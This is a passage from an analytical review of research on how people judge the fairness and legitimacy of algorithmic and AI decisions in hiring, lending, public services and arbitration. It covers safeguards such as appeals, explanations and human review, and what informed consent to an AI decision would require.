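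The effect was largest for interactional justice (−0.21), meaning whether the decision-maker treats people with respect and gives them a proper explanation. It was −0.14 for procedural justice and −0.12 for intention to pursue the job. This pattern fits the relational account of why procedure matters, although only 12 samples measured interactional justice.

People viewed the decision process more negatively when the algorithm decided alone (−0.16) than when it supported a human decision (−0.04, not distinguishable from zero). But their views of the employer, such as how attractive it was to work for, were no worse when the algorithm decided alone (−0.13) than when it assisted a human (−0.16). An employer that keeps a human in charge may therefore convince applicants that its process is fair and still put some of them off.

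The effects vary widely around these averages. If the true effects follow a bell curve and differ as much as Moritz estimates, people would react better to the algorithm in more than a quarter of comparisons. Almost all the studies used written scenarios, and only three were field experiments.

### Feeling reduced to numbers

People object to algorithms partly because they expect them to miss whatever can't be counted. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, call this "reductionism". In their theory, people think an algorithm turns their qualities into numbers and evaluates those numbers without the context that gives them meaning. This resembles the uniqueness neglect that makes patients wary of medical AI.

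In the first of five experiments, 199 people read about a company that was promoting or laying off half its workforce. Either its managers or an algorithm chose the workers, taking into account "a variety of factors". Participants rated the managers' decisions fairer than the algorithm's, with averages of 4.92 and 4.21 on a seven-point scale. They thought the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did (7.5 against 6.0). They also thought it paid as much attention as the managers did to measurable things such as hours worked, but less to leadership, attitude and potential.

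In the second experiment, 1,654 employees of a large private university read about a new process for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay. The description named either a human resources team or an algorithm as the decision-maker, and gave either measurable examples of what the process would consider (such as project completion rate) or qualitative ones (such as leadership skills). Employees rated the process 0.17 points less fair when an algorithm made the decisions, and 0.28 points less fair when the factors were measurable rather than qualitative. People seem to dislike being measured even when humans do the measuring, so a recruiter with a rigid scoring sheet could draw much the same complaint as software.

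The algorithm's effect was also much smaller among these employees (d = 0.11) than in the first experiment (d = 0.50), probably because the university described what the algorithm would consider, whereas participants in the first experiment had to guess. But the description didn't remove the objection entirely, since even an algorithm that considered leadership skills seemed less fair than a team that did the same.

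Newman and colleagues present reductionism as a worry about accuracy, since a decision based on incomplete information is more likely to be wrong. That would make it an instrumental concern. But they add that refusing someone a promotion without considering all the facts probably also feels disrespectful, and their experiments don't separate concern about accuracy from concern about disrespect.

The result of the decision also matters. In the first experiment, people rated promotions 0.63 points fairer than layoffs, a difference almost as large as the one between managers and the algorithm. In *AI Decision Making with Dignity?* (Bankins, Formosa and colleagues, 2022), 446 people imagined receiving good or bad news at work from a manager or an AI. They generally felt the manager treated them with more respect, but on some measures they preferred good news from the AI to bad news from the manager.

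### What job seekers choose

Most of these studies hold accuracy constant or leave participants to guess it, so they can't show how much accuracy applicants would give up for a human decision. Wang and colleagues' conjoint experiment with American job seekers varied accuracy and procedure separately. The table shows how much each feature raised the probability that job seekers chose a system. The last column shows how that effect changed as the share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected rose from 10% to 30%.

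| Feature | Effect on the probability of choice | Change in the effect as errors rise (90% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A human decides, compared with AI alone | 0.272 | −0.046 (−0.067 to −0.025) |
| Appeal | 0.156 | 0.001 (−0.020 to 0.022) |
| Opt-out | 0.129 | 0.005 (−0.016 to 0.026) |
| Explanation | 0.128 | 0.010 (−0.011 to 0.030) |
| Independent bias audit | 0.068 | 0.012 (−0.009 to 0.032) |
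| Wrongful rejections of 10% instead of 30% | 0.285 | – |

Having a human decide mattered about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. In the earlier example, System A let the AI decide alone and had a 10% error rate, while System B offered a human decision and an explanation but had a 30% error rate. If the effects add up, job seekers would choose System B about 63% of the time (0.5 + 0.287 + 0.128 − 0.285), even though it wrongly rejects three times as many qualified people. The 0.287 is specifically the effect of having a human decide while the AI only makes suggestions.

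When the AI screened applicants first and a human decided among those who passed, the effect was 0.257, only slightly smaller. This is surprising, because the AI in effect decides alone to reject anyone who fails the screening. Job seekers may have expected to pass, or they may have read "human decides" without thinking much about which applications the human would see, a misunderstanding that could benefit an employer.

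The bias audit, which New York City requires of employers that use certain automated hiring tools, had the smallest effect. An audit may protect a group of applicants from discrimination, but it gives a rejected applicant no way to get her case reconsidered.

### Is an appeal worth more when the AI makes more mistakes?

To test the instrumental account, Wang and colleagues checked whether the effect of an appeal grew with the error rate.

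Finding no statistically significant growth would not have settled the matter, because a study that is too small or too noisy would find none either. So they used an equivalence test. Before examining the data, they decided that a change of up to 0.05 in either direction would be too small to matter. They would conclude that a feature's value held steady only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lay between −0.05 and 0.05. (A 90% interval is used because the test amounts to two separate tests at the 5% level, one for each limit.)

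The appeal, the opt-out, the audit and the explanation all passed. When the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, offering an appeal made people 15 percentage points more likely to choose it. This effect hardly changed when the error rate was 30%, though it might be expected to triple if people valued the appeal only for reversing wrongful rejections.

The interval also limits how much of an appeal's value could come from correcting mistakes. If one part of that value is fixed and the other is proportional to the error rate, raising the error rate from 10% to 30% would add exactly what the proportional part is worth at 20%. The interval allows an increase of at most 0.022, or about 14% of the appeal's average effect of 0.156.

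Job seekers paid attention to the error rates, since lower rates strongly affected their choices and 92% later recalled correctly that the rates had varied. The result is therefore good evidence against the simplest instrumental account, in which applicants want safeguards in proportion to the mistakes those safeguards could fix. It is weaker evidence that applicants want safeguards as a sign of respect.

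Wang and colleagues acknowledge two other explanations. Applicants may doubt that an employer whose system makes many mistakes would handle appeals any better, so an appeal seems less reliable when it is most needed. They may also take the offer of an appeal to mean that the system is better than its stated error rate. The descriptions mentioned only that an appeal was available, not how long it would take or how often appeals succeeded.

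Applicants may also want an appeal out of self-interest, because it gives them a second chance at the job even if the system was right to reject them. Thibaut and Walker's theory, in which people want influence over the result, would predict this too. The experiment is evidence against error correction as the main motive, but it does little to rule out self-interest in general.

Some job seekers may also have chosen by counting each system's good features, in which case a feature's value wouldn't depend on the error rate. One hint of this is that they valued the opt-out as much when a human already made the decision as when the AI decided alone. It is hard to see what an opt-out would add when a human already decides, except perhaps a fuller look at applications the AI would otherwise screen out. But job seekers can't have been simply counting, because they gave an appeal more than twice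 the weight of an audit.

The experiment also didn't test a system that was almost free of errors. Even at the lowest error rate, one qualified applicant in ten lost out unfairly, which left many errors for appeals to correct. Testing error rates of 1% or 0.1% would show whether people still want an appeal when there is almost never an error to correct.

Human involvement was the only feature that failed the equivalence test. Its effect was 0.285 at an error rate of 10%, 0.289 at 20% and 0.239 at 30%. If people valued human involvement because humans correct errors, the effect should have grown with the error rate. Instead it fell at 30%, possibly because a human who still lets through so many mistakes doesn't seem to be helping. The decline disappeared in a different statistical model, though, so it may not be real.

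### Applying without believing

The same job seekers rated whether an employer has the right to use AI to make hiring decisions, a direct measure of perceived legitimacy. The average was 2.85 on a five-point scale, slightly below the midpoint. Their intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring averaged 3.24.

About 7.8% of respondents (150 people) doubted the legitimacy of AI hiring (a rating of 1 or 2) but still intended to apply (a rating of 4 or 5). However, the two ratings were strongly correlated (0.65), so people who thought AI hiring was illegitimate were usually less keen to apply.

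The 7.8% figure is based on respondents' stated intentions toward employers in general, so it doesn't measure the share of real applicants who use systems they think illegitimate. Someone who says she would avoid AI hiring may change her mind when her savings run out. The figure also leaves out anyone who chose the midpoint on either question.

### When applicants can choose an AI interviewer

The largest experiment with real applicants seems to show much more enthusiasm for AI. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company hiring customer service workers in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025 the company received 70,884 applications, and the researchers randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to three groups. Human recruiters interviewed the first group, an AI voice agent interviewed the second, and applicants in the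 third could choose between the two.

The AI asked about the same topics as the recruiters did, including work experience, career goals and willingness to work changing shifts. At the start of the call, it told applicants that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would evaluate the interview and make the decision. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test. A recruiter reviewed the recording, transcript and test scores and decided whether to offer them a job.

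Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% chose the AI interviewer. Applicants assigned to the AI were slightly more likely to receive an offer than those interviewed by a human (9.73% compared with 8.70%, a relative increase of 12%). They were also more likely to start the job and to still be there a month later. Most of the company's recruiters had expected the AI interviews to be worse.

Part of the explanation may be that the AI gave applicants more opportunity to make their case. Half of its interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters'. But applicants asked the AI fewer questions than they asked recruiters, so its interviews may have been less of a conversation. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, warns that a fluent interview can still reward a way of talking that is unrelated to the job. That doesn't seem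 to have been a serious problem here, since Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 version reports that the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

Applicants who completed a survey thought AI and human interviews were equally fair. They found the AI less natural to talk to, but were about as likely to recommend the company to a friend. Only 14% of those invited completed the survey, so it may have missed people who found the experience unpleasant. In about 5% of AI interviews, the applicant refused to keep talking to an AI.

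The company supplied the data but had no part in the analysis. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post there after the study ended, but this doesn't affect the random assignment.

### How both findings can hold

These results conflict less with Wang and colleagues' than they appear to, mainly because applicants in the Philippines were only choosing who would collect information for a human decision-maker. The AI had an even smaller role there than in the arrangement American job seekers liked best, where an AI makes suggestions and a human decides. Someone could consistently choose the AI interviewer and reject an AI that decides alone.

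This can't be the whole explanation, because people in scenario studies also dislike AI interviews. Moritz reports an average effect of −0.17 for interviews, about the same as for screening applications (−0.15). Qin and colleagues' meta-analysis found that people were more favourable to AI in their attitudes than in their behaviour, so the explanation can't simply be that people object to AI in surveys and then accept it in practice.

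Convenience probably explains much of the 78%. The AI was available at any hour, including straight after the invitation arrived, while a recruiter had to find a time. Remote applicants who eventually started work had waited an average of about half a day for an interview with the AI and almost two days for one with a human. Because the two options weren't equally quick, applicants' choices are a weaker measure of which interviewer they preferred.

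The way the company offered the choice may also have led more applicants to choose the AI. If applicants didn't choose in time, the AI phoned them, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted. By then the easiest option was to stay on the line. Applicants who came to a recruitment centre in person chose the AI less often than those who applied remotely (69% compared with 82%), as one would expect if convenience mattered, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

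Some applicants may have chosen the AI because they feared a biased recruiter. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* includes perceived objectivity, convenience and a more standardised interview among the researchers' suggested reasons. In the survey, 3.30% of applicants interviewed by the AI felt they had faced gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of those interviewed by a human. The second figure represents only 22 people, and how applicants felt after an interview doesn't show why others chose their interviewer. The difference is still relevant to the American experiment, where the alternative to AI was an abstract "human" with no history of inappropriate questions.

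Applicants who chose the AI scored slightly lower on the tests than those who chose a recruiter, averaging 47.5 out of 100 for reasoning compared with 49.8. Weaker candidates may have hoped that an AI would be easier to impress or less intimidating. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes the possibility that employers might treat the choice as a signal of ability, which could count against applicants who chose the AI.

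The labour market was also different. The jobs paid about $280 to $435 a month, in an industry with very high staff turnover where recruitment companies compete to sign people up quickly. An applicant who has approached several companies has good reason to take the first interview available. But a lawyer hoping to join a particular firm might see an AI interviewer as a sign that the firm isn't very interested in her.

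These applicants were fairly positive about AI, with 47% expecting it to affect them well at work and 19% badly. In a 2023 Pew survey cited by Wang and colleagues, about two-thirds of US adults said they would not want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help make hiring decisions. Moritz also found that using algorithms damaged people's view of an employer in the United States (−0.21) and Germany (−0.14). The effect in India was positive (0.13) but could easily have been due to chance. The 78% may therefore be a poor guide to what applicants elsewhere would choose.

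Even in the Philippines, applicants who chose the AI interviewer didn't necessarily approve of AI. Of the surveyed applicants who expected AI to affect them badly at work, 65% still chose it as their interviewer. Some may have thought AI was a good interviewer but also a threat to their future job, and someone applying to a call centre could reasonably believe both.

No experiment of this size has yet let real applicants choose between a human and an AI that makes the final decision. PSG's voice agent could take on that role and sound the same on the phone. If the company let it reject the weakest candidates, Derek Mobley's complaint against Workday, that no person had read his applications, would also apply to those candidates. The applicants who chose the AI in 2025 did so in a process where a recruiter would review their interview, so their choice doesn't show whether they would accept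 being rejected by the AI alone.

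## Which safeguards raise acceptance, and do they also make decisions fairer?

Appeals and personal explanations usually make AI decisions seem fairer, but announcing that a company uses AI, or that somebody oversees it, often does not. Researchers know much less about whether these safeguards improve the decisions themselves, and a safeguard can reassure people without correcting any mistakes. The call centre applicants in the Philippines, for example, knew that a recruiter would evaluate their interview with the AI, but didn't know how carefully.

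### Notice

In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Martin and Waldman (2022) tested several safeguards in nine online surveys of roughly 400 to 550 Americans each. Participants read short stories about companies' decisions, such as whom to hire, which insurance claims to pay and which songs to suggest. After each story, they used a slider from −100 to 100 to show how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate. In some surveys, each story also mentioned a safeguard. The table shows how much each safeguard changed the rating compared with simply notifying people that a computer program had made the decision.

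| Safeguard | Stories without an outcome | Stories with an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to a review board | +4.5 | +8.3 |
| Yearly outside audit for bias | −3.0 | +3.0 |
| Professional who oversees the system | −6.5 | −0.4 (not significant) |
| Assessment of the system's impact | −6.6 | −4.6 |

Only the appeal did better than notice in both kinds of story, and notice had no consistent effect. When the stories mentioned no outcome, the average rating was lower with notice (about 21) than without any safeguard (25.5). When they mentioned one, it was higher with notice (about 18) than without (14.1). The figures for notice assume that each safeguard appeared equally often. Different people took each survey, so these comparisons are rough. Perhaps a safeguard worries readers who hadn't thought about what could go wrong, but reassures those already thinking about a rejected applicant.

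Notice doesn't change the decision, but people need it to use other safeguards. An applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her has no reason to ask for human review. That is a good reason to require notice even where it lowers acceptance.

### Explanation

Reasons help most when they concern the person's own case. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) describes an experiment at a Max Planck Institute with 4,250 people, chosen to match the German population in age, gender and education. Participants read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother applying for a bilingual daycare place and a graduate applying for a master's course. The authority's letter to each applicant either carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated. Participants rated the fairness of the decision and of the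 applicant's treatment from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

The researchers also varied the reasons in the letters. The mother's letter told her that she had no daycare place, and some versions gave no reason. Others cited only "the applicable regulations", which explains nothing, since any lawful decision follows them. Some gave the general rule that places depend on the capacity of the chosen centres. The most detailed versions also applied this rule to her, with either a causal explanation (the centres she had named were full) or a counterfactual one, which describes what would have changed the result (she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away).

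The table shows how many points each kind of reason added to the fairness rating, averaged over the three cases. The last column shows how much lower people rated an automated decision than a human one with the same kind of reason.

| Reason in the letter | Added to a human decision | Added to an automated decision | Human-AI fairness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.58 |
| Empty reference to regulations | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
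| General rule | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Causal explanation | 0.82 | 1.21 | 0.19 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.21 |

Personal reasons narrowed the fairness gap by about two thirds, even though the human official gave the same reasons. In the robot court experiments, neither a hearing nor an interpretable decision narrowed the gap this way. Perhaps people assume that an official has looked at the case but want some proof that a computer has.

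None of the letters gave the mother a daycare place, but she could learn from the counterfactual explanation to apply further away next time. Such an explanation is less useful if it depends on something the applicant can't change, such as her age.

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people about an imaginary customer whom a bank had refused a loan. An explanation made people think the bank had informed the customer more fairly, but it had little effect on how fair they thought the procedure was. This limits what explanations can achieve, because people's overall view of fairness depended more on the procedure than on the information.

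### Appeal

People thought better of the bank's procedure when Kim could contest the refusal, but they still didn't think Kim had much of a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's voice at −1.84 without an appeal and at −0.81 or −0.65 with one, depending on the kind of appeal. An appeal comes only after the bank has decided, and people in the older experiments on voice preferred to speak before the decision.

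An appeal raises perceived legitimacy most when the outcome is bad. Martin and Waldman's participants gave decisions with bad outcomes an average legitimacy rating of −4.1 when the story mentioned no safeguard and 17.9 when it mentioned an appeal. For good outcomes, the average rose only from 33.2 to 35.8. Brockner and Wiesenfeld found the same pattern for fair procedures in general. Even with an appeal, Martin and Waldman's participants rated bad outcomes as less legitimate than good outcomes without one.

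Unlike notice, an appeal can correct mistakes, but only if people use it. Suppose an insurer refused 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly, and that 0.2% of the patients appealed and 90% of those won, the rates that families suing UnitedHealth allege. Twenty patients would appeal and 18 would win, so the insurer could cite a generous appeals process while at least 982 of its 1,000 wrong refusals stood.

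People seem to value having an appeal without thinking much about how useful it would be. Yurrita and colleagues found that an appeal improved people's view of the procedure about as much without an explanation as with one, even though an unexplained refusal is hard to argue against. Job seekers also valued an appeal about equally whether the hiring system made many mistakes or few.

### Human review

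The evidence on how people see human review is mixed. In the 2026 experiments on judges, even minimal review closed the gap in perceived fairness. But Yurrita and colleagues' participants did not think the bank's procedure was fairer when a person checked the algorithm for mistakes, and Martin and Waldman's participants never rated a professional overseer higher than notice alone.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked 1,598 Americans to rate the fairness of procedures officials might use to predict crime, admit pupils to schools or decide where refugees should live. The procedures differed in how much work the human did. Those in which a human always analysed the case as well as using the algorithm averaged 5.20 out of 7. The average was 4.89 when a human decided without an algorithm, 4.84 when a human usually relied on the algorithm's analysis alone, and 4.64 when the algorithm decided alone.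 The difference between 4.89 and 4.84 could easily be due to chance. An agency could therefore replace its officials' own analysis with occasional checks and lose very little perceived fairness, even if the checks caught few mistakes.

Some people want a human involved for reasons other than checking the AI's decision. In written comments, 75 of Yurrita and colleagues' participants asked for more human involvement, whether or not the story already included an overseer. Some wanted Kim to be able to discuss the application with a person who might show compassion, which an overseer who never meets Kim can't offer.

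To improve decisions, a reviewer has to correct more mistakes than they introduce. Suppose that each decision is either right or wrong. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its wrong decisions that the reviewer overturns, and f the share of its right decisions that the reviewer overturns. Review then reduces the number of mistakes only if:

e × c > (1 − e) × f

If an AI is wrong in 10% of cases, human review improves accuracy only if the reviewer overturns wrong decisions at more than nine times the rate of right ones. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, the rate must be more than 99 times as high. Human review therefore becomes harder to justify on grounds of accuracy as AI improves.

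Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found that people chose an algorithm more often when they could adjust its estimates, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate on the whole. The 292 participants in Switzerland predicted how American pupils had done in a maths test, using an estimate from either an algorithm or another person. Participants knew that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to submit the estimate unchanged and 73% of the time when they could adjust it. They also felt more confident in their predictions when they could make adjustments. However, they were less likely to adjust an estimate when it was badly wrong than when it was nearly right.

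The extra seven percentage points suggest that organisations will adopt algorithms more readily if their staff can intervene. They don't show that decision subjects will be happier, because the participants weren't being judged. Most participants were also students, and they received no feedback to learn from. Sele and Chugunova note that the trade-off probably depends on the reviewer's expertise, the algorithm's reliability and whether the reviewer can understand the information the algorithm used. The problem also extends beyond test scores. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) found that incorrect advice from a supposed AI system affected people's judgements of criminal defendants.

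Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that failures like these are typical. He compared 41 policies from around the world with research on how people work with algorithms, and concluded that people can't reliably provide the oversight the policies call for. In his view, the policies also do harm, because they make faulty systems look safe and let agencies and software suppliers shift the blame to junior staff. Green would instead require an agency to justify in writing using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that any human oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved this justification.

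Green makes a strong case against requiring human review without first testing it, but he doesn't show that review always fails. In Utah, the doctors who first reviewed the chatbot's recommendations to renew prescriptions disagreed with 9% of them, so they weren't simply approving everything. We can't tell from that rate whether they were right to disagree, and Mosene, Burmeister and colleagues (2025) point out that there is little evidence on how human review works under real conditions.

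### A human-like manner

An organisation can make its AI seem more human instead of adding a human. Ochmann, Michels and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived algorithmic fairness*, invited 801 people to apply for well-paid market studies. They varied how human-like the recruiting algorithm seemed and how much applicants learned about it. Both changes mainly affected how respectfully treated and well informed the applicants felt.

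A human-like manner can also soften people's reactions to a loss. In two experiments reported in *When algorithmic managers fail to fulfill their promises* (Fousiani, Cremer and colleagues, 2026), 506 employees in total read about an algorithmic manager that broke a promise. They thought the outcome less fair when the promise was transactional, such as one about pay, than when it concerned the working relationship, and this difference was greater when the manager had few human-like traits. Human-like traits therefore made a broken promise about pay seem less unfair, although the employee in the story lost just as much. Fousiani and colleagues warn that these traits could undermine accountability by encouraging employees to treat software as a person.

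A human official's courtesy is at least weak evidence that the official has paid attention to the case, but a designer can give the same courteous wording to a careful AI system and a careless one. Conversation can improve a decision if it brings out relevant facts, as it may have done when the AI interviewer in the Philippines covered more topics than recruiters did. But an employer could get that benefit without giving the AI a human name or face.

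### The effect of winning

Whether people get the result they want may affect their views more than any of these safeguards. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, told 929 people in Germany that an AI would allocate work tasks, working hours, garden plots and kindergarten places among them and other participants. In fact, the other participants were fictional, and the researchers granted a random half of each person's requests. Before learning the results, participants saw no explanation of how the AI decided, a short summary of what it considered, or a technical account with a diagram of a neural network.

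A favourable result was the strongest predictor of whether participants trusted the AI, accepted its decision and thought the decision fair. They also thought the same procedure was fairer when they got what they wanted. The explanations made no difference on average, even to people who had lost out. The evidence against a general effect of the explanations was very strong. The Bayes factors were all 0.003 or lower, which means the data were at least 300 times as likely under a model without the effect as under a model with it.

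Esch and colleagues' explanations covered the AI's method, not the reasons for a particular result, and participants received them before they had any bad news to make sense of. These differences may explain why the findings seem to conflict with Henning and Langenbach's. An employer may therefore benefit much less from publishing a general account of its hiring software than from giving each rejected applicant a reason.

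The effect of winning also complicates the older research on why people accept decisions, such as the federal arbitration study. If a larger award makes the procedure seem fairer, some of the award's influence on acceptance will look like the influence of the procedure. Such surveys could therefore underestimate how much outcomes matter.

### Can organisations manufacture legitimacy?

MacCoun calls procedural fairness a "double-edged sword" because people's wish for voice and respect makes it easier to govern them without force, but also leaves them open to manipulation and exploitation. He raises the possibility of "false consciousness", where people might support an arrangement because it treats them politely, even though it harms them.

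Organisations can apparently raise perceived fairness with very little effort. In Henning and Langenbach's study, an empty reference to regulations raised the perceived fairness of a human official's decision about half as much as a real explanation did. When a human decided the university case, there was no detectable difference between the two. An official who wanted to save time could reasonably conclude that applicants don't need real reasons.

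Even a true explanation can mislead. Henning and Langenbach point out that the same decision often has several counterfactual explanations. Suppose a bank would have given an applicant a loan if she had earned €200 more a month, or if she had lived in a different district. If the bank mentioned only her income, its explanation would be true, but she wouldn't know that her address had counted against her.

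A bank could also publish a simple rule that appears to explain a complicated system but hides its bias, which computer scientists call "fairwashing". For example, if 1,000 people apply for a loan, the bank's software might refuse everyone who earns less than €30,000. It might also refuse 50 people who earn more, because they live in a poor district. If the bank announces that it refuses only people who earn less than €30,000, that rule will match 950 of the 1,000 decisions. The bank could truthfully call the rule 95% accurate, even though the other 5% are the people it treated unfairly. An auditor with all the decisions could find the pattern by checking where those 50 people live, but a single applicant could see only that the rule didn't fit her own case, which she might assume was a mistake.

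### When perceptions reveal real treatment

Weak safeguards don't always satisfy people. For automated decisions, a causal explanation raised fairness ratings four times as much as the empty reference to regulations did. People who read about Kim evidently recognized that an appeal is a poor substitute for being heard. Experienced professionals also care about treatment. MacCoun reports that lawyers in arbitration cases, like their clients, gave more weight to the quality of treatment than to the money. Tax advisers also cared about dignity in an audit, although they paid more attention to the result than taxpayers did.

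Perceptions are most informative about what people can observe. A benefits claimant knows whether anybody asked for her evidence and whether the reasons in her letter fit her circumstances. If hundreds of claimants complain that the reasons don't fit, the office has good evidence that something is wrong with its procedure. But a claimant can't observe how often the system makes mistakes, or whether it treats people like her worse than others. High satisfaction ratings are therefore weak evidence that a system is accurate or unbiased.

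Good treatment has also become easier to imitate. When an official had to write every letter, a detailed one was a fairly reliable sign that somebody had read the file. A language model can now write a fluent, personal letter in seconds, whether or not the reasons it gives decided the case. As more organisations use such letters, applicants will have less reason to be reassured by them, unless somebody independent checks the reasons against the decisions.

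People do object strongly to unfair decisions when they know what the decisions were based on. Martin and Waldman's participants rated good outcomes 33.2 on average, but −34.2 if the decision was partly based on the person's race. Adding an appeal raised this only to −24.6. Ratings were also only slightly higher for human decision-makers than for algorithms, averaging −17.1 and −20.7 when some decisions depended on race or the day of the week. But these participants knew that race was a factor only because the researchers told them. A real applicant would probably need an audit to find out, and an audit was the safeguard that job seekers valued least.

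## What would make consent to an AI decision valid?

A job applicant can think highly of an employer's appeals process without having given the employer permission to judge her with software. The best-known account of what such permission requires comes from medicine. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, the philosophers Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp (1986) argue that a person gives informed consent when she intentionally authorises somebody to do something, with substantial understanding and without substantial control by others. They treat intention as all or nothing, but understanding and freedom from control as matters of degree, which must be substantial but need not be complete.

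Consent can mean that a person knowingly authorised something, or that an institution's rules for consent were satisfied. A hospital may hold a correctly signed consent form from a patient who thought it concerned her insurance, so the rules were satisfied but she did not authorise the treatment. Conversely, a 16-year-old may fully understand an operation and agree to it but be too young for the law to accept her agreement. A ticked box on a recruitment site is good evidence of consent only in the second sense.

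A job applicant who puts up with screening software because she needs work hasn't authorised its use. Two builders who agree in writing to let an AI draft the ruling in their dispute have authorised it, because nobody would have been entitled to use the AI on them without their agreement. One way to tell the cases apart is to see what happens when somebody refuses. An organisation that would use the AI anyway has told people about it but hasn't asked for their authorisation.

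Faden and Beauchamp hold that persuading people with good reasons does not control their choice and that coercion always does. Manipulation falls in between, depending on how hard it is to resist. A company that charges less for an AI decision gives people a reason to choose it. If its form preselects the AI and hides the alternative, the company is relying on people not to notice it.

### What a person has to understand

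Faden and Beauchamp require a person to understand the facts that matter to her choice. For general anaesthesia, these are mostly the risks and the alternatives, and patients validly consent to it although scientists still dispute how it causes unconsciousness. If consent to an AI model's decisions required understanding how the model works, not even its developers could consent, because nobody can yet fully explain why a large language model produces one sentence and not another.

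A roofer trying to recover $40,000 from a property developer might have to choose between letting an AI draft the ruling and going to an ordinary arbitrator. She can give valid consent to the AI option without understanding neural networks, but she needs to know that the AI writes a draft before a person decides, how often such drafts are wrong in cases like hers, what the ordinary arbitrator would cost, and whether anyone can correct a mistake. She also needs to know who is responsible for the result, which most of the prostate patients surveyed about AI diagnosis also considered important.

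Error rates are hard to supply for legal decisions. A missed cancer usually becomes apparent eventually, but no later event reveals who should have won a contract dispute. A provider could ask experienced arbitrators to decide some closed cases without seeing the AI's drafts, then compare their decisions with the AI's. Suppose two arbitrators agree on the winner in 85% of cases, and the AI agrees with each of them in 84%. The roofer would learn that replacing an arbitrator with the AI changes the winner about as often as replacing one arbitrator with another. She wouldn't learn whether any of them is right, but she wouldn't know that in ordinary arbitration either.

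She also can't tell from an average error rate whether the AI does something she would refuse on any terms. She might tolerate an AI that misreads one invoice in 20, but not one that treats a foreign surname as a sign of dishonesty, even if it made fewer mistakes overall. How a model reaches its decisions therefore matters to consent when some grounds would be unacceptable. An independent tester can look for such grounds without explaining the model's internals, for instance by changing the surname on a file and seeing whether the decision changes.

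Philosophers disagree about whether the roofer must understand all this information for her consent to be valid. Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent*, argue that a person must understand what she is agreeing to and that she may refuse, but that for much other information, such as the risks, proper disclosure is enough. On their view, the roofer's consent is valid even if she skips the page of error rates, whereas on Faden and Beauchamp's view it may not be if the figures would have mattered to her. Millum and Bromwich's view seems right for two companies with lawyers, who can decide for themselves what to read, but it is harder to defend when the provider knows that hardly anyone reads the page.

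Ordinary people are more lenient still. For *Commonsense Consent*, Roseanna Sommers (2020) gave people over two dozen scenarios in which someone agreed to something because of a lie about a matter they cared about. The scenarios covered surgery, medical research, police searches, contracts and sex. On most philosophers' accounts, a person deceived in this way hasn't validly consented, but most of Sommers's respondents thought the consent was valid.

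Some of this disagreement may be about what "consent" means. A respondent who says that a deceived person consented could mean only that the person said yes, and still think the liar did something wrong. Sommers's results also concern what people believe about consent, so they can't show that Faden and Beauchamp set the wrong standard. But they suggest that asking customers whether they consented is a poor test of valid consent, and that a company that conceals its use of AI may hear few complaints from customers that they didn't consent.

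Sommers relates her findings to an old distinction in criminal law. Courts have traditionally held that a lie about what act is taking place prevents consent, but a lie about the reasons for agreeing to it does not. It isn't obvious which kind of lie a hidden AI involves. If the roofer believes an experienced engineer is deciding her case, and the engineer signs whatever the AI produces, the roofer has agreed to an arbitration and received a signed award. Whether she got what she agreed to depends on whether "arbitration" means getting a ruling or having a particular person consider her case.

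### Does agreeing to a procedure cover every result?

A bad result doesn't undo an agreement to the procedure that produced it. If two friends toss a coin for the last concert ticket, each accepts beforehand that they may lose. The toss would settle nothing if the loser could then withdraw. Similarly, the roofer's consent to a ruling can be valid even if she later thinks the ruling is wrong.

She agrees to the range of results the procedure can produce when it works as described, including mistakes at about the rate she expected. She accepts the risk that the AI will misread her invoice, but not a decision made without it, because that would be a different procedure. The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* of July 2026 list a fault of this kind among the known issues in its AI arbitration software. The page of case highlights may wrongly indicate that a claimant submitted no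 position statement. The association asks users who see this to contact it so that it can confirm the arbitrator has everything.

An update to the model changes the decision procedure. Most updates are harmless, and consent should remain valid after any change that a reasonable person in the roofer's position wouldn't have cared about. But a reasonable person might still object to an update that reduces errors on average. Suppose an AI wrongly decides 5% of each type of case. A new version lowers this to 3% in disputes about late payment, which make up nine tenths of the total, but raises it to 10% in disputes about defective work. The overall error rate falls to 3.7% (0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 10%), so the provider can truthfully advertise the new version as more accurate. Yet a homeowner with a leaking roof who agreed to the old version now faces a 10% risk of a wrong decision instead of the 5%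 she accepted.

For a case that lasts a few weeks, the provider can keep the same version of the model until the end. That won't work for an agreement signed years before any dispute, since neither side would want a five-year-old model. The parties could instead agree in advance to any later version that passes a published test for each type of dispute, and keep the right to refuse one that fails.

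Changes in human oversight need the same treatment as changes in software. A patient in Utah who used the prescription chatbot while doctors were checking every order has not, by doing so, agreed to let it act alone.

### The AI arbitrator

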